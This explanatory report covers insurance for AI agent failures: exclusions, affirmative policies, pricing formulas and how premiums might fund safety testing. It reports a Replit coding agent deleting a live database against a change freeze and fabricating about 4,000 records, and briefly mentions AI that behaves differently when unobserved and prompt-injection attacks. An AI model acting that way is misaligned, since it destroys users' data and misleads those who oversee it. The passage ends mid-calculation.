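# Insurance for AI Agent Failures as a Source of Money for Safety Testing

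## How could insurance pay for the testing of AI agents?

AI agent insurance covers businesses for losses that AI agents cause. An AI agent is an AI system, built on a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), that plans and takes actions, such as sending money or changing software, with little human oversight. Specialist insurers and startups have begun to sell this insurance. Some ask for an audit or technical test of the agent before they insure it, or offer a lower price to firms that pass one. People who work on AI safety are interested in this because testing is expensive, and a firm in a hurry to release a product may skip it. An insurer that will have to pay for the product's failures has a reason to want it tested, and perhaps to help pay for the testing.

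Much of the writing on the subject comes from people who sell the insurance or the certificates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of how the market could work. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that publishes a standard for AI agents and offers insurance alongside it. His co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, as well as academics and employees of AI companies.

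### How an agent's mistake becomes a bill

A failing agent can cost a company money in two ways. A first-party loss is damage to the company's own systems, data, operations or reputation, and it doesn't depend on anyone making a legal claim. In an example from Trout and colleagues, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had ordered a freeze on all changes, then generated about 4,000 fake records. A liability loss occurs when the agent harms a customer, a business partner or a member of the public, who then claims against the company.

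The usual example of liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked in the same reply, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and applied within the 90 days but received no refund, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

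The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, it had failed to do so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, the total was C$812.02.

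Accounts of the case tend to overstate it. Trout and colleagues write of "courts", but a single small-claims tribunal made the ruling. The chatbot was also not an agent in the sense defined above, because it answered a question and took no action. It may not even have been AI in the current sense. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the ruling by the Canadian law firm McMillan, says the decision leaves unclear whether the tool used artificial intelligence. The reasoning probably still applies to agents. If a company is liable for a false statement by its chatbot, it is hard to see why it would not be liable when its agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account.

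Air Canada was a deployer, the industry's term for a company that uses an AI system in its own business. Deployers often rely on two other companies. A foundation model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the general-purpose model, and a developer builds a product on top of it. Any of these companies can suffer a loss, so any of them might buy insurance.

### What a policy contains

An invented example will serve for the vocabulary. A software firm runs a customer-service agent and buys a policy for one year. The price, or premium, is $150,000. The deductible, which is the part of a loss that the firm bears itself, is $100,000. The policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $5 million, and it usually applies to all the year's claims together. If the agent causes one covered loss of X dollars, and X is more than the deductible, the insurer pays

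min(X − 100,000, 5,000,000).

The insurer therefore pays $600,000 of a $700,000 loss. It pays $5 million of an $8 million loss, and the firm pays the other $3 million. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. If this policy excluded errors that originate in the underlying foundation model, and such an error caused the $700,000 loss, the firm would pay all of it.

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, passing on part of their premiums and risk so that one bad year does not ruin them. Trout and colleagues put the share of premiums that goes to reinsurers at 50 percent in cyber insurance, the existing line of business closest to AI cover.

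Insurers face moral hazard, the tendency of customers to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. A deductible helps with moral hazard because the customer still bears part of the loss. Audits and tests help with both problems, which is where the idea of insurers as a kind of private regulator comes from. Baker and Swedloff (2012), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sorted the tools that liability insurers use against the two problems into seven categories and argued that these tools can act on customers much as regulation does. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, went further and claimed that in some areas private insurers could outperform government in creating incentives for safe behaviour.

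*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written without AIUC's financial support, describes insurers' mixed record on safety. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and funded safety research. They have also underpriced risk to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

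### Who does what

A firm that wants cover normally goes to a broker, who finds an insurer and negotiates terms. The insurer, also called a carrier, takes the premium and promises to pay claims. In a new line of business, it may lack the expertise to underwrite, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. It can then delegate underwriting to a managing general agent, a firm that can commit the insurer to a policy and sometimes handles claims, though the insurer still pays them.

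An auditor examines the customer's AI system and its management and reports what it finds. The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which is an old problem in all auditing. Trout and colleagues argue that insurance would help. By some estimates, the United Kingdom alone has more than 500 firms selling AI assurance services, and these firms have little money at stake if they pass a bad system. An insurer that relies on the audit has money at stake because it pays the claims.

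Some of these roles can be closely linked. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors and planned to offer a standard, audits against it and liability cover as one package. The company describes the audits as independent. In them, auditors try to make an agent fabricate answers, leak data or act dangerously.

### Four routes from the premium to a test

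Insurance can pay for a test only if the failure being tested for would cost somebody money. Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents include diffuse harms to society that insurers cannot cover, because no one can sue over them. Insurers have no reason to test for these harms, however serious they are. When a particular person or company would bear the loss, insurance could fund testing in four ways.

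The most direct way is for the insurer to make an audit a condition of cover. The customer pays the auditor, so the insurer spends nothing. In the scheme that Trout and colleagues describe, the auditor first checks technical safeguards, working practices and legal policies, then gives the customer time to fix any failures before a second round. After that, testers repeat the technical tests about every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year. A customer will accept this only if it needs the insurance, for instance because its own clients refuse to buy from uninsured suppliers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it, but this is weak evidence of how many would also pay for an audit.

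Competition between insurers is the other difficulty, since a customer who dislikes the audit can look for a policy without one. According to Trout and colleagues, price competition left cyber insurers without the leverage to require basic security measures, such as a second proof of identity at login, and requiring them earlier might have reduced the surge in ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021.

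Insurers could also offer discounts, so that customers pay for tests and repairs to lower their premiums. In a forecast made at AIUC's launch, its co-founder and chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that systems that pass the company's audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do. Older lines of insurance do offer such discounts. According to Trout and colleagues, excellent security can lower cyber insurance premiums by up to 25 percent, and nuclear insurance premiums can differ by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports.

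Suppose the agent of the firm in the invented example has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $700,000 loss, and that a test costing $20,000, together with the repairs it prompts, would halve that chance. The insurer would save an expected 2.5 percent of the $600,000 it covers, or $15,000, and the firm would save 2.5 percent of its $100,000 deductible, or $2,500. Their combined saving of $17,500 is less than the test costs, so on these figures the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to make the test worthwhile for the firm without losing money.

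Now let the possible loss be $2.1 million. The insurer's expected saving rises to $50,000, while the firm's stays at $2,500. The test has become worthwhile for the two of them together, but the firm will not buy it for its own sake. It needs a discount of more than $17,500, about 12 percent of its premium. The insurer can afford that and still come out ahead, provided it believes that the test result predicts claims. If it cannot tell a good score from a lucky one, it will charge everyone the same, and the test will not happen. (The sums leave out lost customers and damaged reputation, which give a firm reasons of its own to test.)

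The size of the loss matters just as much when the insurer does the testing itself and pays for it out of premiums. Nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants they covered, and some cyber insurers continuously scan their customers' networks for weaknesses. An insurer gains from this only on the share of the risk that it keeps. If the insurer in the example passes half of every loss to a reinsurer, its saving falls from $50,000 to $25,000, barely more than the $20,000 cost of the test. A customer can also move to a competitor at the next renewal, and the competitor then benefits from the repairs. For small policies, a premium of a few thousand dollars cannot cover a hands-on test. Trout and colleagues expect that cheaper automated tests, and usage data from the foundation model providers, would eventually make it practical to assess these firms. Customers would have to agree to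 either, and the quality of a test depends on how much access they give the testers.

Finally, insurers can pool their money for research or common standards. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and car insurers fund the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Trout and colleagues want a similar body for AI agents, but an insurer that contributes nothing benefits almost as much as one that pays. Trout finds the same problem among AI developers, who underinvest in safety research because its costs are fixed and come early, while competitors get much of the benefit. Joint funding therefore needs insurers that together cover a large part of the market, and total losses among their customers big enough to justify a research budget.

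Air Canada's C$812 loss would not have justified paying for testing, but companies now face larger claims. Trout and colleagues mention a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over false statements from an AI search feature that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

### Testing a product and studying a model

"Safety testing" covers two activities, which different people pay for. The first, product testing, examines a particular system in a particular use. It includes performance evaluations, which measure how an agent behaves under the conditions it will meet in use, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail. For the customer-service agent, testers might count how often it misstates the refund rules in a thousand ordinary conversations, then try to trick it into revealing another customer's details.

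Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. They are partly concerned with systems more capable than today's, which might behave well in tests but differently once they have more freedom to act. The most extreme case is what Trout and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. These researchers, and the people who test models for dangerous abilities, mostly work for the model developers, universities, non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

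The boundary is not always clear. Trout and colleagues list the deletion of a database by Replit's agent under "alignment failures" because the agent acted against its user's instructions. A good product test might well have caught the problem, but that would lead to a repair in one product, without necessarily showing why the model behaved that way or whether its successor will.

Audits and discounts mostly support product testing. A bank that deploys an agent can buy evidence about that agent, add safeguards or restrict what the agent may do. It cannot retrain another company's model, and it has little reason to pay for knowledge that every other bank would share. The same is true of an insurer that inspects one customer at a time. Money for alignment research would more plausibly come from joint funding, or from policies sold to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable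 models. Those policies would have to cover far larger losses, and Trout and colleagues expect conventional private insurers to offer virtually no cover above about $50 billion.

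## Which AI agent failures are insured today, and which are excluded?

Most of the insurance that might pay for an AI agent's mistake today comes from policies with no wording about AI. These older policies cover broad kinds of loss and don't exclude those involving AI, so they cover AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses, at a price meant to reflect them. Since 2025, many insurers have filed clauses that would end silent cover, while a few, including several startups backed by larger insurers, have begun to sell affirmative cover.

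### Policies that never mention AI

Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and attacks on computer systems. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, pays when a firm's faulty work costs a client money, and technology companies buy a version of it for their products. General liability insurance pays when a firm injures someone, damages their property, or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers managers when shareholders or others sue them over how they ran the company.

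Which policy might cover an AI loss depends largely on what the injured party alleges. Fenwick, an American law firm, writes in its policyholder guide *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that a claim about defective software may fall under technology E&O, while a claim that a hiring tool discriminated is more likely to fall under employment practices insurance. A claim that staff pasted customers' data into a chatbot could fall under cyber insurance. Fenwick regards cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for now, although insurers did not design them for harm caused by an AI system's output. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), thinks cyber or property insurance may cover income lost when an AI system fails, such as when a logistics platform breaks down and disrupts a supply chain. Both firms advise companies that want their claims paid, so they have reason to interpret old policies generously.

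Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, a seller of affirmative cover, report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk was in silent cover as of March 2026. They took the figure from a fact sheet by the broker Aon that they list as consulted in December 2025, so it is probably a little older than the date they give. It is also an informed guess. It is hard to see how anyone could have measured it when, according to a view quoted in the same passage, many insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they do not ask about AI and have no data. The general picture is easier to believe, since Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September 2026 that most insurers were still silent on AI.

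Silent cover pays for very little testing. An underwriter who has not asked whether a customer runs agents cannot require an audit of them or give a discount for a good result, and a firm with an unsafe agent may pay the same premium as a firm with none. Insurers also learn little from the claims because, as Trout and colleagues point out, AI losses are scattered across several kinds of policy, so no single team sees enough of them to become expert.

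### What the exclusions remove

Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140 percent from the year before. Many insurers have responded with exclusions. The most widely available ones come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. ISO's generative AI exclusions are dated January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to use them.

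The forms apply to general liability insurance and define generative AI the same way, as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses" such as text, images, audio, video or code. This definition appears in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. The definition covers agents built on language models and chatbots that only answer questions.

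The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) whenever the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a firm with that form would still have cover if its agent gave instructions that led to a physical accident. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate part of the insurance, which applies to harm that occurs after a firm has sold a product or finished a job.

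How much these exclusions remove depends largely on how courts read "arising out of". *What construction companies should know*, by the large insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an engineering drawing that staff prepared with AI, then reviewed and approved. If an error in the drawing contributes to a structural failure, the insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. A contractor that had tested its AI tool carefully would therefore lose cover on the same terms as one that had never checked it. Presenters cited in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* say the definitions also fail to separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. Broad definitions can also hurt the insurer. National Law Review notes that a definition wide enough to include predictive text invites the argument that the clause is ambiguous, and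 courts read ambiguous clauses against the insurer.

The ISO forms probably affect fewer agent failures than the attention they receive suggests. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, whereas the typical agent failure is a misdirected payment, a deleted file or a false promise to a customer. These losses are more likely to fall under an E&O or cyber policy.

Exclusions have appeared in E&O policies as well. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary insurance protects those who manage employee benefit plans). It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, including people unconnected to the policyholder. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*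 (2026) reports that it also excludes claims over a firm's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, its internal policies on AI, and its breach of any legal duty concerning AI. The exclusion would almost certainly apply to a shareholder suit accusing directors of supervising an agent badly.

Other insurers have written narrower exclusions. Philadelphia Insurance's draft clause for its combined technology E&O and cyber policy excludes content created for a third party with generative AI. Hamilton Select's clause for professional liability excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

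In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that Berkley's form excludes 39 of the threats. They counted only three for the ISO forms because they included only threats that the published wording directly excludes, and they expect these forms to exclude more in practice.

### Forms filed and forms attached

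ISO publishes an exclusion form, and an insurer files it in each state where it wants to use it. Once the regulator has approved the form or allowed it to take effect, an underwriter can attach it to a particular customer's policy, often at renewal, and only then can it defeat a claim. The published counts come from state filing records, so they don't show whether underwriters attached the exclusions to policies.

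The most often quoted count of generative AI exclusions is 2,369. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes this as the number insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The original count, by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, was slightly different. According to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the firm found 4,078 state-level records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, including some for other kinds of policy, such as errors and omissions (E&O) and umbrella cover, which adds to the limits of a firm's other policies.

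"In force" appears to mean that the insurer may now use the form in that state. Since the records are by state, an insurer that files one form in thirty states presumably appears thirty times. But the count leaves out most "non-admitted" insurers, which do not have to file their forms with the states and often take on unusual risks. Trout and colleagues report that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms submitted, so regulators have not been much of an obstacle.

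None of this shows how many customers have lost cover. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expected rapid adoption but said that competition could hold some insurers back, since broad AI exclusions make policies less attractive to buyers. Late in 2026, Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. George Lewin-Smith, whose startup Testudo sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, which looks wrong so far. Bloomberg Law told policyholders to worry more about ordinary exclusions, such as those for contractual liability or professional services, which an insurer can also invoke against an AI claim. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in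 November that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies, though they may have been spreading from a low starting point.

### Policies that name AI

The market for affirmative cover is small, and most of the public information about it comes from marketing. Leung and colleagues found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 possible pairings of a threat with a product or exclusion. Of those 461, 52.7 percent were affirmative cover, 27.5 percent silent and 19.7 percent excluded. They counted cover as affirmative if the insurer's description named the threat or used wording broad enough to include it. They say a count based on signed policies would find substantially less affirmative cover.

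In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) summarises an interview in which AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist described it. The policy covers financial loss from an agent's fabrications, data leaks and unauthorised advice. Customers buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. AIUC tests the system against its own standard, AIUC-1, using red teaming among other methods, and the score helps determine the design of the policy. Established insurers carry the risk, but the summary omits their names, the policy's limit and its exclusions. Kvist expected AIUC to lose money at first while it gathered data.

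Leung and colleagues list AIUC's maximum limit as $50 million, the highest in their catalogue. Trout and colleagues also give $50 million as the ceiling for standalone AI policies in July 2026, but they cite the websites of AIUC and Munich Re and a trade-press article about Armilla, so the figure may well come from AIUC itself. The claim to be "first" can be true only in a narrow sense, because several of the products described below are older. Perhaps none of them had been written for a single company's agent.

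The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. It covers developers who guarantee their customers that an AI model will perform to a certain level. If the model falls short, the developer owes the customers compensation, and Munich Re covers that amount. The main risk is model drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. For example, if a developer guarantees that its fraud detector will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments, and after a year it catches 88 percent, the developer pays its customers and recovers the money from Munich Re.

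This arrangement needs an agreed test of whether the developer has broken its promise, which makes it hard to apply to agents. A coding agent does thousands of different things, unlike a fraud detector, which does one thing that can be scored, and the serious failures are rare. Leung and colleagues counted only 12 of the 55 threats as covered by aiSure, against 44 for AIUC. They list Munich Re as aiSure's carrier, with the insurer Mosaic also involved.

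Armilla, a managing general agent, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025 with backing from the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London. Leung and colleagues name Chaucer and Axis Capital as the insurers behind it. The policy's limit rose to $25 million in January 2026. It covers liability for AI errors, including fabricated answers, and Leung and colleagues counted 30 threats that it covers. Armilla also sells a warranty that AI vendors can offer their own customers as a selling point. Trout and colleagues expect narrow guarantees of this kind to make up a shrinking share of the market.

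**Testudo** began underwriting in January 2026, also with backing from Lloyd's. Its policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims the customer receives while the policy is running. It covers intellectual property infringement, defamation, bodily injury, property damage, unintended disclosure of protected information, and financial loss to others from an AI system's errors. These are all harms to others, so the policy would not pay for damage an agent did to the customer's own systems. At launch, Testudo intended to insure companies that use other vendors' AI, and it turned away firms that sell AI products as a service or modify foundation models.

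In Leung and colleagues' catalogue, AIUC's product is the only one whose notes mention a required audit. Testudo promised that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Instead, it offers brokers reports on a client's exposure to generative AI and monitors AI lawsuits. If buyers prefer Testudo's approach to AIUC's, insurance will pay for less testing.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced the newest of these products, a policy aimed at AI agents that will be available to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. National Law Review reports that cover depends on an "AI Incident", which can occur when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy can pay for the customer's own losses, including the cost of responding to an incident and correcting the output,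 transactions sent to the wrong place, runaway charges for AI usage, and "LLMjacking", in which a thief uses the firm's access to a language model at its expense. It can also pay claims by others for discrimination, intellectual property infringement, injury and property damage. National Law Review's account mentions no limit or testing requirement.

Leung and colleagues' catalogue includes several other products, most of them additions to existing insurance:

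| Product | What it adds | Insurer listed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA XL generative AI endorsement | AI cover within a cyber policy | AXA XL | October 2024 |
| Vouch AI insurance | AI cover for technology startups | Vouch, with Hiscox's Corix division | 2024 |
| Google Cloud AI endorsement | AI cover for cloud customers, with no individual threats named | Beazley, Chubb, Munich Re | May 2025 |
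| Coalition deepfake endorsement | Help after an impersonation by fake audio or video | Coalition | December 2025 |
| HSB AI liability | AI liability cover for small businesses | HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems, including a vehicle programme for Uber | Apollo's syndicate at Lloyd's | Uber programme announced March 2026 |

Affirmative policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Insurers have a reason to insist on a declared model, because any test they relied on was of that model. But a firm that switches its agent to a newer model mid-year might lose its cover without noticing. The black-box exclusion could remove almost all cover for agents built on large language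 models, since even the companies that train these models cannot fully explain what they do.

Coverage limits are also low for big companies. According to Trout and colleagues, the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover as the market offers, and today's products are expensive, in short supply and often narrow in what they cover.

### One deleted database, several policies

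Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database in 2025 despite an order to freeze all changes. Suppose a similar agent deletes an online retailer's database, and the retailer spends $300,000 restoring its records and loses $400,000 in sales in the meantime. The retailer can claim from its own insurers or from the software company that sold it the agent.

The retailer would probably try its cyber insurer first. National Law Review discusses a comparable case, in which an AI note-taker invents part of a patient's record and a doctor misdiagnoses the patient. It warns that cyber policies are meant for security and privacy failures, not an isolated malfunction, although their wording varies a great deal. The retailer had given the agent access to the database, so the insurer would say that nobody broke in. The retailer could reply that the freeze had withdrawn the agent's permission, so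 the deletion was unauthorised. It may not need to show this if its policy also covers income lost through a system failure.

Property insurance is less promising, because the insurer would object that deleted data is not physical damage. General liability insurance pays for harm to others, so it would not cover the retailer's own loss. If customers sued over their missing orders, the insurer could dispute whether those were property damage. If the policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer could cite that too.

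An affirmative policy might cover more of the loss. An agent that ignores a freeze has exceeded its authority, which is an event Cowbell names, and restoring the records might count as correcting the agent's output. Coverage of the $400,000 in lost sales is more doubtful, because National Law Review does not include lost income in its list of losses. Testudo's policy would not help, since the loss is the retailer's own.

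If the retailer claims against the software company, the company's technology E&O policy is the natural one to cover the claim. National Law Review presumes that an E&O policy sold to an AI vendor would not exclude losses caused by AI. However, the contract between the two firms may cap the company's liability at, say, one year's subscription fees. The insurer would then owe no more than that, and the retailer would bear the rest of the loss. An absolute exclusion like Berkley's would probably defeat the claim. Philadelphia's narrower clause leaves more room for dispute, because it concerns content created for a third party. The roughly 4,000 fake records that Replit's agent produced look like content, but it is less clear that a deletion counts as content.

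The software company could also have bought a policy like AIUC's, provided that it chose this kind of failure as one of its covered risks. That policy might still exclude errors in the underlying foundation model. The insurer would then want to blame the model, and the company would have to argue that its own product was at fault, perhaps for letting the agent write to live data. Trout and colleagues say such disputes are often impossible to settle without proper technical logs.

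In this example, only an insurer that sold cover on AIUC's terms would be likely to have tested the agent beforehand, and that test could have revealed the failure only if it included an order to stop.

### What buyers and underwriters believe

The earlier figure that more than 90 percent of business leaders want cover for generative AI comes from an October 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. Trout and colleagues cite it without giving the number of respondents. They add that demand is strongest among technology providers, companies backed by private equity or venture capital, and firms in finance, law and medicine. The survey asked about generative AI in general, so it is little evidence of demand for cover for agents in particular. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects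 for fear of errors and malfunctions. Some of them would no doubt welcome insurance, but others may be waiting for the technology to become more reliable.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriting firms at Lloyd's, surveyed its members about AI risk. Of those who replied, 94 percent were underwriters, and nearly half thought their policyholders managed the risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. They take the gap as a sign that underwriters underestimate the risk.

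The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two surveys asked different groups about different things, and a firm might manage its chatbot adequately without a mature system for agents. Trout and colleagues concede that underwriters may also have picked the better-run firms, although they doubt that this explains the whole gap. If insurers mostly do not ask their customers about AI, it is also unclear what the optimistic half based their answer on.

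## How does an insurer set the price of covering an AI agent?

Insurers set most of their prices from past claims. Suppose a car insurer covered 100,000 similar cars last year and paid 5,000 claims averaging $4,000 each. It paid out $20 million, or $200 per car. That $200 is the expected loss per car, and next year's customers will each pay that amount plus something for inflation, expenses and profit. The insurer can also divide its customers into groups, such as younger and older drivers, and charge each group according to its own record. The method works because the insurer has thousands of claims to learn from and next year's driving will be much like last year's.

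AI agents offer neither advantage. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write that histories of closed (settled) claims do not yet exist for agents. Losses do happen. In a Gallagher survey cited by Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, one in five insurance professionals reported that their customers had already had losses linked to AI. But few of those losses reach an insurer as a claim that somebody has labelled as AI, and small numbers are unreliable. An insurer that expects 1,000 claims a year will typically see the count vary by about 3 percent through luck alone, while one that expects ten will see it vary by about 30 percent. Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they rarely record what an incident cost, as Trout and colleagues point out. (Their lead author works for AIUC, which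 sells agent insurance.)

Agents also change during the policy year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task an agent can finish without human help doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. A customer might also replace the underlying model, or let the agent issue refunds it could previously only recommend. Claims from two years ago may therefore involve products nobody uses anymore.

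Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and raising the limits as claims data builds up. Trout and colleagues think this would leave AI insurers permanently behind the technology, and propose basing prices largely on tests of the current system. AIUC has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but insurers have priced new risks with little data, as nuclear insurers did in the 1970s.

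### The formula

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × loading for correlated losses) ÷ (1 − margin)

The first three terms make up the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident. Where data on AI claims are missing, an insurer can use data on similar incidents without AI, since a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure, such as one conversation, and exposure is the number of those units in a year. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues consider this crude, because a firm with one internal tool for summarising documents could have the same revenue as a firm with many customer-service agents.

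System specification and sector are multipliers, and a value of 1 means average risk. The system specification multiplier reflects features that affect the risk even if the size of the effect is uncertain, such as the agent's defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. Some defences only look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. Others, such as CaMeL, keep outside data separate from the agent's instructions, which gives a firmer guarantee and should lower the price. The sector multiplier makes a financial firm pay more than a retailer that uses the same agent to manage its stock, because a financial error can bring in regulators and cause market losses.

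An underwriter has to avoid counting a customer's safeguards twice. If testers measured the error rate with those safeguards switched on, the safeguards have already lowered the probability term, and a further discount for them would make the policy too cheap.

The loading for correlated losses is an extra charge for the risk that a single event will cause losses for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain part of the price. They think the risk is low now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly.

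The insurer turns its loaded expected loss into a price by dividing it by one minus the margin. With a 35 percent margin, it divides by 0.65, which leaves 65 cents of each premium dollar for losses. Trout and colleagues call this a profit margin, but nothing else in the formula pays for brokers' commissions, staff or claims handling, so in practice it would have to cover those too. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates AI adoption using a premium with separate components for expected loss, extreme losses and expenses. The component sizes are assumptions, so the simulation does not show what insurers actually charge.

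### An invented premium

In this invented example, a company's customer-service agent handles 1,000,000 chats a year. Testers find one harmful error per 20,000 chats, or 50 a year. Two percent of these errors lead to a claim, so the insurer expects one claim a year. Claims average $40,000, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year.

The agent has better safeguards than most, which gives a factor of 0.9. It works in a fairly risky sector, for a factor of 1.2, and the insurer adds 30 percent for correlated losses:

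40,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.3 = $56,160

56,160 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $86,400

If the company halves the error rate, the premium also halves, because the formula multiplies everything together. The company then saves $43,200 a year, so the premium alone justifies spending at most that much each year on the improvement. If the extra engineering and testing cost $60,000 a year, the company would need another reason to do it, such as keeping its customers.

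The real discount would probably be smaller than $43,200. Halving the error rate saves the insurer $20,000 a year in expected claims. The other $23,200 appears because the amounts added by the multipliers and the margin shrink in proportion, but the insurer's staff would cost as much as before, and an outage at the company that supplies the underlying model would do just as much damage. An insurer that passed on only its savings on expected claims would offer a $20,000 discount.

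### Using tests in place of claims

The probability term comes mainly from performance evaluations, in which testers count the agent's errors in realistic chats. Trout and colleagues compare the result to an actuarial table built from simulation instead of history. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, can help an underwriter sort applicants roughly, but they are less useful here because they don't reproduce a particular company's chats.

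Red teaming helps an insurer estimate severity. If testers try hard and cannot get the agent to send money without approval, the insurer has some reason to lower its estimate of the worst case, although a better attacker might succeed. The insurer still needs data on past incidents to estimate average severity.

Fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, is meant for systems in which several agents work together. Testers corrupt one agent's output, for example with fabricated data, and see whether the other agents catch the error or act on it. The test also helps in estimating severity, because an error that spreads through the whole system will usually cost more than one that stops at the first agent.

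Tests do not measure the share of harmful errors that become claims, which the invented example sets at 2 percent. That share depends on whether customers notice the error, whether the law gives them a claim and whether they bother to make one. If the true share were 4 percent, the premium should be twice as high. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a pass or fail on a benchmark task does not show how much money was at stake or whether anyone could claim for it.

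### What a test can miss

Small samples often miss rare failures. Suppose that testers run 1,000 chats and see no harmful errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean chats in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

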